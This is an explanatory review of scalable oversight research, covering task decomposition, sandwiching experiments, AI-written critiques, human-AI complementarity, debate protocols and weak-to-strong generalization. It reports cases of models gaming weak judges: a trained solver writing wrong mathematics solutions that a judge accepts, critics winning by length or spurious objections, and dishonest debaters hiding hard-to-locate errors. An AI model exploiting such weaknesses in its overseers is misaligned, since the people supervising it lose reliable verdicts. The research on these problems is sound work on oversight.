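The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), they asked how to make good use of limited human oversight when training an AI system. For instance, a person could spend an hour inspecting a room that a robot has cleaned, but not after each of a million training attempts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) restated the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires.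 Hiring more inspectors might be enough for the cleaning robot, but it would not help if none of them could follow the work. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Splitting a hard judgement

Several proposals divide a judgement that is too hard for a person into parts she can handle. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. In the simplest version, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes, the developer repeats two steps:

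1. A person answers questions with the model's help.
2. The developer trains the model to give the answers that the person and the model reached together.

Suppose a model can check ten pages of a contract. A person can then check a 100-page contract by dividing it among ten copies of the model and combining their findings. Once the model has learned to check 100 pages on its own, she can use ten copies of it to check 1,000 pages.

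Errors can build up in this process. If each ten-page check is right 99% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, ten checks will all be right about 90% of the time, and 100 checks only 37% of the time. Dividing the work also hides some problems, such as a contradiction between page 3 and page 970. Christiano and colleagues showed that amplification could learn complex behaviour efficiently, but they tested it on algorithmic problems, which are easier to divide than most work.

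*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out the research direction behind recursive reward modelling, a related proposal. People first use RLHF to train assistants that help with evaluation. They then judge a more capable model's work with the assistants' help, and train that model on their judgements. A person reviewing a research plan might have one assistant that looks for statistical mistakes and another that searches for earlier studies. She can train both because she can judge what they produce. Neither assistant can assess whether the idea deserves five years of work, so she still has to make the hardest part of the judgement herself.

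Whoever divides a judgement into parts first has to understand what it depends on. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini broke questions into about nine parts each and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 25 points for questions about long texts and 18 points for Humanity's Last Exam, though the samples were small. It made no difference when the task was to detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote questions about gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

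### Sandwiching

Testing these methods on a system that outperforms everyone would be difficult, since nobody could confirm that the resulting judgements were right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, a way to test them on existing models. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then mark the results.

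In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get a model to give sound medical advice. They are not allowed to consult a clinician or the medical literature. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, because people supervising a superhuman system would have no experts to correct them afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which answer keys replaced the experts and people could talk to the model but not train it. Five people answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Another five answered questions from QuALITY, which are about stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 without.

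| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and combining their answers raised the score further. But they were overconfident. When the combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. This is a serious weakness because an overseer without an answer key needs to know which answers she can trust.

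The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not, though their accuracy hardly improved as they went along. The researchers excluded one person from each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model. The experiment needed participants who did worse than the model on their own, but excluding these two made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless.

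### What people already knew

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026, reanalysed these data. On the exam questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations should have led to more right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and believed the model on the rest.

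That strategy could account for the whole improvement. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others will score 57%, as people did alone. If she instead accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, she will score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

Bowman and colleagues found this, and the model also scored 57% when they simply asked it for an answer. The calculation favours the strategy, because a model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. Hard questions may cause both long conversations and wrong answers, so the message counts don't prove that the questioning was useless. But if some of the gain came from knowledge that people had and the model lacked, the gain will shrink as models learn more.

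The results on the story questions look more encouraging. Conversation length made no difference, and participants said they asked the model for quotations and then found them in the text. This lets a person check an answer without reading the whole story, as long as the relevant evidence fits in a few quotations.

### Researching a wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-option questions on topics that most participants knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and chose the questions so that its answers were right 75% of the time. A participant who always accepted the model's answers would therefore score 75%.

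In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly worse than the model's. Each person had one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and they got 72 of those 192 questions right. Their final accuracy of 71% means they also got about 100 questions wrong where the model's original answer was right.

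In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, so the person needed no skill. In another 40, people noticed contradictions or worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways. A model that is wrong but consistent would be harder to catch.

Half the participants had also read arguments the model wrote for both options, much like a single round of debate. They did better than the others when the model was wrong. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit.

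The second experiment gave people internet access and more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning first, and half also saw a list of points that GPT-4 suggested checking. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, while always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. The suggestions may have been too weak to help, since experts thought only about 40% of them would be useful to a non-expert.

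People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong argument can contain many true statements, and someone who confirms several of them may come to trust the conclusion too. The researchers paid some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not remove the effect.

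Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the AI answer lowered people's scores, but it suggests that choosing the right judge can matter more than giving every judge the same assistance.

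Evaluators may have this bias even if nobody shows them the model's answer. Someone checking whether an advanced model is safe probably knows it is usually right about other things, and may expect it to be right about its own safety.

### Critiques written by AI

An AI system can also help by pointing out a possible flaw instead of proposing an answer. A specific flaw is often easy to confirm, even for someone who would never have noticed it. For example, they can check whether a program crashes on empty input by running it with an empty input.

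In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues showed that people found more flaws in the answers they were reviewing when they saw a model's critiques. The number of flaws found rose at every level of severity, but most for minor ones. Reviewers with critiques took about as long as those without. The model had learned from critiques written by the same group of people, so it mostly helped them be more careful. The result doesn't show that it could teach them to recognise flaws they would not have understood.

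In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train OpenAI's CriticGPT to write critiques identifying bugs in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. It also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that people had rated as flawless, most of which weren't about code.

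But CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs. Their main contribution was therefore to reject false alarms, which is useful but requires them to understand an alleged bug well enough to dismiss it. RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, so it may do the same to wrong critiques.

Evaluators have since used similar automated searches to find faulty problems in FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Engineers checked the flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks and rejected about one flag in eight. Neither review shows how many faults went unnoticed, because checking the flagged problems does not reveal faults in the others.

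### Combining two imperfect judges

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, combining their judgements could give better results than either alone, which researchers call human-AI complementarity. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) demonstrated this on a realistic task, checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models.

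An AI checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among them reached 80.6%. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they used the people's vote instead, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%.

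They also tried nine kinds of assistance. Showing people the checker's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right, but made them less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better:

| Accuracy of individual people | No assistance | Search results and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where the checker was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
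| Where the checker was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

The improvement in cases where the checker was wrong could be due to chance, but the evidence did no detectable harm. The combined system reached 91.3% when it used a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence.

This benefit disappeared in a later round. With more practice, unassisted people's individual accuracy had risen to 82.7%, and showing people the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Combining unassisted people's judgements with the checker's still reached 90.3%, so people remained useful even though the assistance no longer helped them. All these figures depend on an answer key from careful human raters, which may count some of the checker's correct verdicts as mistakes.

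Most attempts at combining judgements have done less well. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding standard, since a team can outperform unaided people and still not meet it. Combining the two reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in tasks that involved creating content. The combinations usually outperformed both parties when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI when it was better. That pattern is discouraging for oversight of systems that outperform people, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

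Xu and colleagues found a similar result with a newer model, comparing GPT-5-mini with people on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The model scored 68.9%, people scored 49.9%, and the best combination of the two scored 69.3%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. People got the right answer where the model got it wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The researchers used the model's confidence to try to identify those questions, but on the deception tasks its confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether its answers were right.

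For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual claims, possible lies by AI systems and unsafe plans by AI agents. A committee of people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the correct judgement whenever either was right would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But the methods they tried for choosing between people and AI scored, on average, 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two.

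Chance also inflates the 78.0%. On yes/no questions, random guessing would be right on about half the questions an AI gets wrong, and a perfect referee would choose the guess in exactly those cases. No real referee could do this, because only the correct answer distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. People's mistakes overlapped less with each model's than Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes overlapped with each other, which is better evidence that people contributed something real.

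AI assistance seemed to reduce even this contribution. Where Sonnet was wrong, unassisted committees were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for committees whose members had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet. Where Sonnet was right, the assisted committees were 7.3 points more accurate, so average accuracy hardly changed. People with assistance were also worse at recognising detailed unsafe plans, with 81.2% accuracy compared with 89.7% without it. The study did not establish that assistance caused these differences, but they fit what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people an AI's verdict.

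How much human help an AI system needs depends partly on how well its confidence predicts its mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents that audit medical records and send uncertain cases to a person. GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than Claude Sonnet 5, at 72.8% of cases against 72.5%, but it needed more supervision. To make the combined system 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

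### Specialists who only rule answers out

A question may cross so many fields that no single expert can answer it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025; ICLR 2026) proposes using specialists who can each say only that an answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may not know what a patient has but may be able to rule out heart disease.

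Suppose each question has four options, each in a different specialist's field. The evaluator picks one of the four specialists at random and asks her whether the option in her field is correct. If she says yes, the evaluator has the correct answer. If she says no, the evaluator can rule out that option, which is equally likely to be any of the three wrong ones because the choice of specialist was random.

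An AI system that answers correctly never picks the ruled-out option. When it answers wrongly, it picks that option a third of the time on average. If its answers match the ruled-out option on 5% of these questions, it must therefore be wrong on about 15% of them, so its accuracy is about 85%. In general, with K options and a match rate of m, the estimate is

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)m

The estimate is less precise than one from an ordinary answer key. With 300 ruled-out answers and a true accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 4 points for 300 known answers. Matching the answer key's precision would take about 3.4 times as many questions. This multiple rises quickly with more options and weaker systems, and is 71 for questions with 16 options and a system with 20% accuracy.

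The evaluator can also use the questions on which a specialist says yes. Out of 1,000 questions with four options, the specialist would say yes on about 250 and rule out an answer on the other 750. At 85% accuracy, the two sets give almost equally precise estimates, and combining them is better than using either alone. Yin and colleagues found that combined estimates were generally more stable across several benchmarks. They also used ruled-out answers to guide an automated search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-made designs.

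No specialists took part in these experiments. The ruled-out answers came from existing answer keys, so no correct answer was ruled out by mistake. Real specialists would make some errors, and the formula magnifies them. If 2% of the ruled-out answers were correct, an 85% accurate system would appear to be about 80% accurate.

The method also works only for questions with a fixed list of options. It estimates a system's average accuracy without showing which of its remaining answers are right. It helps most when the necessary knowledge exists but is spread among many people, so it would still penalise a system for finding a cancer that no doctor can see.

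## Does debate between AI systems help a weaker judge find the right answer?

People who see an AI system's answer often come to believe it, even when it is wrong. Debate gives them a second AI system that argues against the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer:

1. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer.
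2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. The developer rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both learn to win.

After training, a user can take the first answer without running a debate.

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The person doesn't have to consider every fact about both places, because each debater raises only the objection most likely to win.

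The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for a particular kind of question.

### Ten rounds to find one bad line

Suppose Alice has added up an account book of 1,024 lines and says the final balance is $80,000. Bob says this is wrong. The judge has time to check only one line.

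Alice first states the balance after line 512. If her final balance is wrong, at least one half of the book must contain a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then states the balance in the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 lines to 512, then to 256, and after ten rounds to a single line. Alice might then claim that the balance was $41,300 before line 700 and $41,900 after it, although line 700 records a deposit of $500. The judge adds $500 to $41,300, gets $41,800, and rules against Alice.

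A book with a million lines would take 20 rounds, and the judge would still check one line. If Alice's figures are all correct, Bob loses whichever half he picks.

This works because Bob has added up the book himself and knows where Alice's figures go wrong. The judge also has to see the real line 700, since, as Irving and colleagues point out, nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

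### The theorem and its conditions

A judge H who reads one argument x for a claim q can settle questions of the form "is there an x that makes H(q, x) true?" These are the NP problems, whose "yes" answers come with short proofs. If Bob can reply with an objection y, Alice wins only when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true.

Each further round of debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the kind of question the judge can settle. Irving and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs with a single prover can settle.

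The theorem assumes that both debaters argue perfectly and that the judge never misjudges the final statement. It also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy for debates with human judges, not a prediction about them.

In theory, debate can also work when the judge reads very little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for a calculation made of s elementary logical steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

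### Judges who could not see the text

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. A program that saw only six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The agents could choose misleading pixels but not invent any.

Early experiments with people were less successful. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer QuALITY's questions about long stories.

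Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer debates and skilled debaters. They recruited 19 people to debate and judge, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

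Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter. In half of their mistakes after consultancy, judges had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely answered its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer, and judges were more accurate in those cases than when it argued for the right one.

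In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved the AI debaters by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. They also measured how often judges got the answer right without help.

| Experts and judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | not measured |
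| GPT-4 experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | not measured |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo experts, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more correct verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to fewer. This matters because training would make the systems more persuasive whether or not they were honest. However, Khan and colleagues warn that the result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

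### Judges who could see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before several AI judges, most of them weaker. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but the results were less encouraging when compared with the judge answering alone.

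On tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, most judges did better with debate than without help, but better still when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage. It significantly helped GPT-3.5 but not Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the weakest judge did better without it.

A judge who hasn't read a story is close to guessing, so she has a lot to gain from debate, and one genuine quotation may settle the question even if she reasons poorly. If she can see a whole mathematics problem, she lacks only the ability to solve it, and the debaters' reasoning helps only if she can follow it. The early successes therefore show that debate can bring out evidence, but we can infer less from them about whether it can make up for a judge's lack of ability.

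Consultancy is also easy to beat when researchers assign half the consultants the wrong answer, because a judge who believes everything she hears will score 50%. In open consultancy, the AI system argues for the answer it thinks is right. Gemini chose the right answer to 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, so the same judge would score 84% on them.

Kenton and colleagues found that open consultants, AI systems that argue for an answer they have chosen themselves, convinced judges about equally often whether they were right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent challenges that answer, judges rejected somewhat more right answers but were much better at spotting wrong ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile in training, because rewarding wrong answers teaches the system to repeat them.

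### When a critic is worth hearing

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution and defended it. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison case, open consultancy, had no critic.

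The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must find the rule behind patterns of coloured squares. The researchers could check every solution automatically.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. For each of the two verdicts,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it, and R is the share of the cases deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

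Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points on three of the five pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two. The last column of the table shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution itself.

| Debater and judge | Tasks each solved alone | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
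| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74%, 65% | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, but the critic made it a much better judge. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

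Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that only the successful pairings met. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also has to check the critic's objection, for example by running through the input that supposedly breaks a program. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic said.

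Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them. This advantage did not predict where debate would help, because an objection adds little when the judge could have found it alone.

One critique provided almost all the benefit. On the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who wants a verdict on one answer can therefore save money by skipping the later rounds. On the programming tasks, a second consultant did not have the same effect as a critic, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

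Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. In each pairing, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The study did not use the verdicts to train any models, and all its tasks had answers a computer could check. Before relying on debate, a developer can measure whether the critic outperforms the judge, but only on tasks with known answers.

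The critics could also agree with a correct solution, and they seldom invented objections. In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic. These results are reassuring if the critic is honest, but they don't show what would happen with a critic that had learned to mislead.

### People with beliefs of their own

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people already had opinions, COVID-19. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about it and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which could cite relevant sources.

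Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference between the two methods was largest for people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% after debate and about 56% after consultancy. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptics also scored higher after debate (69.0%) than after consultancy (64.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

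The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the others, at about 60%, so the study was not a hard test of whether debate can correct false beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They picked ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The five experiments involved 507 people in total.

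Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The increase after debate exaggerates how much people learned, because a group that starts below 50% would also improve by guessing at random. With around a hundred people in each group, the nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be chance. A larger pool, which included judges from the group experiments, was right only 61.3% of the time after debate, but that result is less likely to be due to chance.

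Combining judges' votes helped more than letting them discuss the question. A vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time after debate, up from 45.8% before it. In the groups that held a discussion after reading the debate, accuracy stayed at about 62%.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they replaced the human judges with AI models. When the models weren't told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Researchers often use AI judges because they are cheaper than people, but these results suggest that an AI judge may be a poor guide to how people would do.

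*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 human judges and found that the way a debater presented its case could shift their verdicts by 8.6 points, whichever side was right.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, but most experiments only prompt existing models to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge had no answer key. In one version it saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw a critique by the model that wrote the solution. The critique earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

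Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its gains. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on an answer key. The two-point improvement is small, but avoiding the later decline is valuable because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

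In early runs, the critic also gained an unfair advantage by writing longer and longer critiques. It soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

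The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but adding a round in which the model answered the critique offset this. Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from later rounds, though they were judging finished answers rather than training the models that wrote them.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the account-book example, Bob could find the bad line. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that in more complicated debates, a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

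Suppose, for example, that Alice says 8,051 is prime because no number from 2 to 89 divides it. She is wrong, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. She splits her claim into smaller ones, such as "nothing from 2 to 10 divides it" and "nothing from 11 to 20 divides it". All of them are true except the one that covers 83.

Bob can find 83 in this case, but if the number has 600 digits, he may have no practical way to find its factors. He can still use a quick test to show that the number is not prime. He then knows that one of Alice's claims is false but not which one, and she may not know either. If there are 1,024 claims and he has to repeatedly choose between halves at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

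The judge could run the quick test herself here, but a long argument about a medical treatment usually has no such test. She also can't reject an argument just because Bob says it has a flaw somewhere, since he could say that about a sound one.

### Three replies to the problem

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In their method, the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the solution is. A person could help train a model to write contracts by judging a few sentences from each, whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand. But the honest debater must be able to write out its reasoning in steps that people can judge, and an AI system may quickly reach a conclusion through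 reasoning that would take far too many such steps to write out.

The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to challenge one of his estimates. If one claim in a hundred is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true, and Alice doesn't know which estimate to challenge.

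This works only if small errors in Bob's estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims to be true doesn't meet this condition. If the claims are independent and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is about 90%. Bob would therefore need extremely precise estimates to know whether to believe the argument.

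*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two further limits of prover-estimator debate. The protocol guarantees honest answers on average, so it may still fail on a particular question. Bob's winning strategy can also depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes it hard to learn in training. Their method handles the same class of problems without either limit.

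In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says two-thirds qualify. If the claim is false, the real share is at most half, so at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't qualify. If Bob picks one of her papers at random, he has at least a 25% chance of catching her, even if he doesn't know which ones are bad.

If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can win by pointing out that her argument is too sensitive to a single error.

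The debate then moves to the paper Bob picked, which Alice has to defend with another set of smaller claims. If Bob has a 25% chance of choosing a false claim at each of five levels, each debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. About 3,100 debates would catch it with 95% probability. That is a lot, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion or so claims at the bottom of five levels with 99 claims at each branch. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

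All of this assumes that an honest Alice can support her conclusion with enough evidence that a few mistakes in it would not overturn the conclusion. She often can when many separate studies agree, but a research plan may depend on one assumption that nobody has tested.

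## Does oversight hold up as the gap in ability widens?

Debate and AI assistance try to improve a weak judge's verdicts. Another approach accepts that the verdicts will contain mistakes and relies on the stronger system to work out what the judge meant. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small language model in place of the human judge:

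1. They fine-tuned the small model, the teacher, on correct answers.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect labels.

They measured success by the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closed:

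performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of 20 points, or 60% of the gap, but still gets 28% of the answers wrong.

A student model that copied its teacher perfectly would do no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues hoped for more because a large model may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to show which task is wanted. Similarly, a fluent French speaker who saw a beginner's marks on a set of sentences could work out that the marks were about grammar, and then rely on her own knowledge.

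Students did beat their teachers in almost every case, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (22 datasets) | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% across the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers, up to 40% or more across small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
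| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies: 10 to 20 points more |

The confidence method rewards the student for confident answers, even when they differ from the teacher's labels. It can also reinforce the student's mistakes, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

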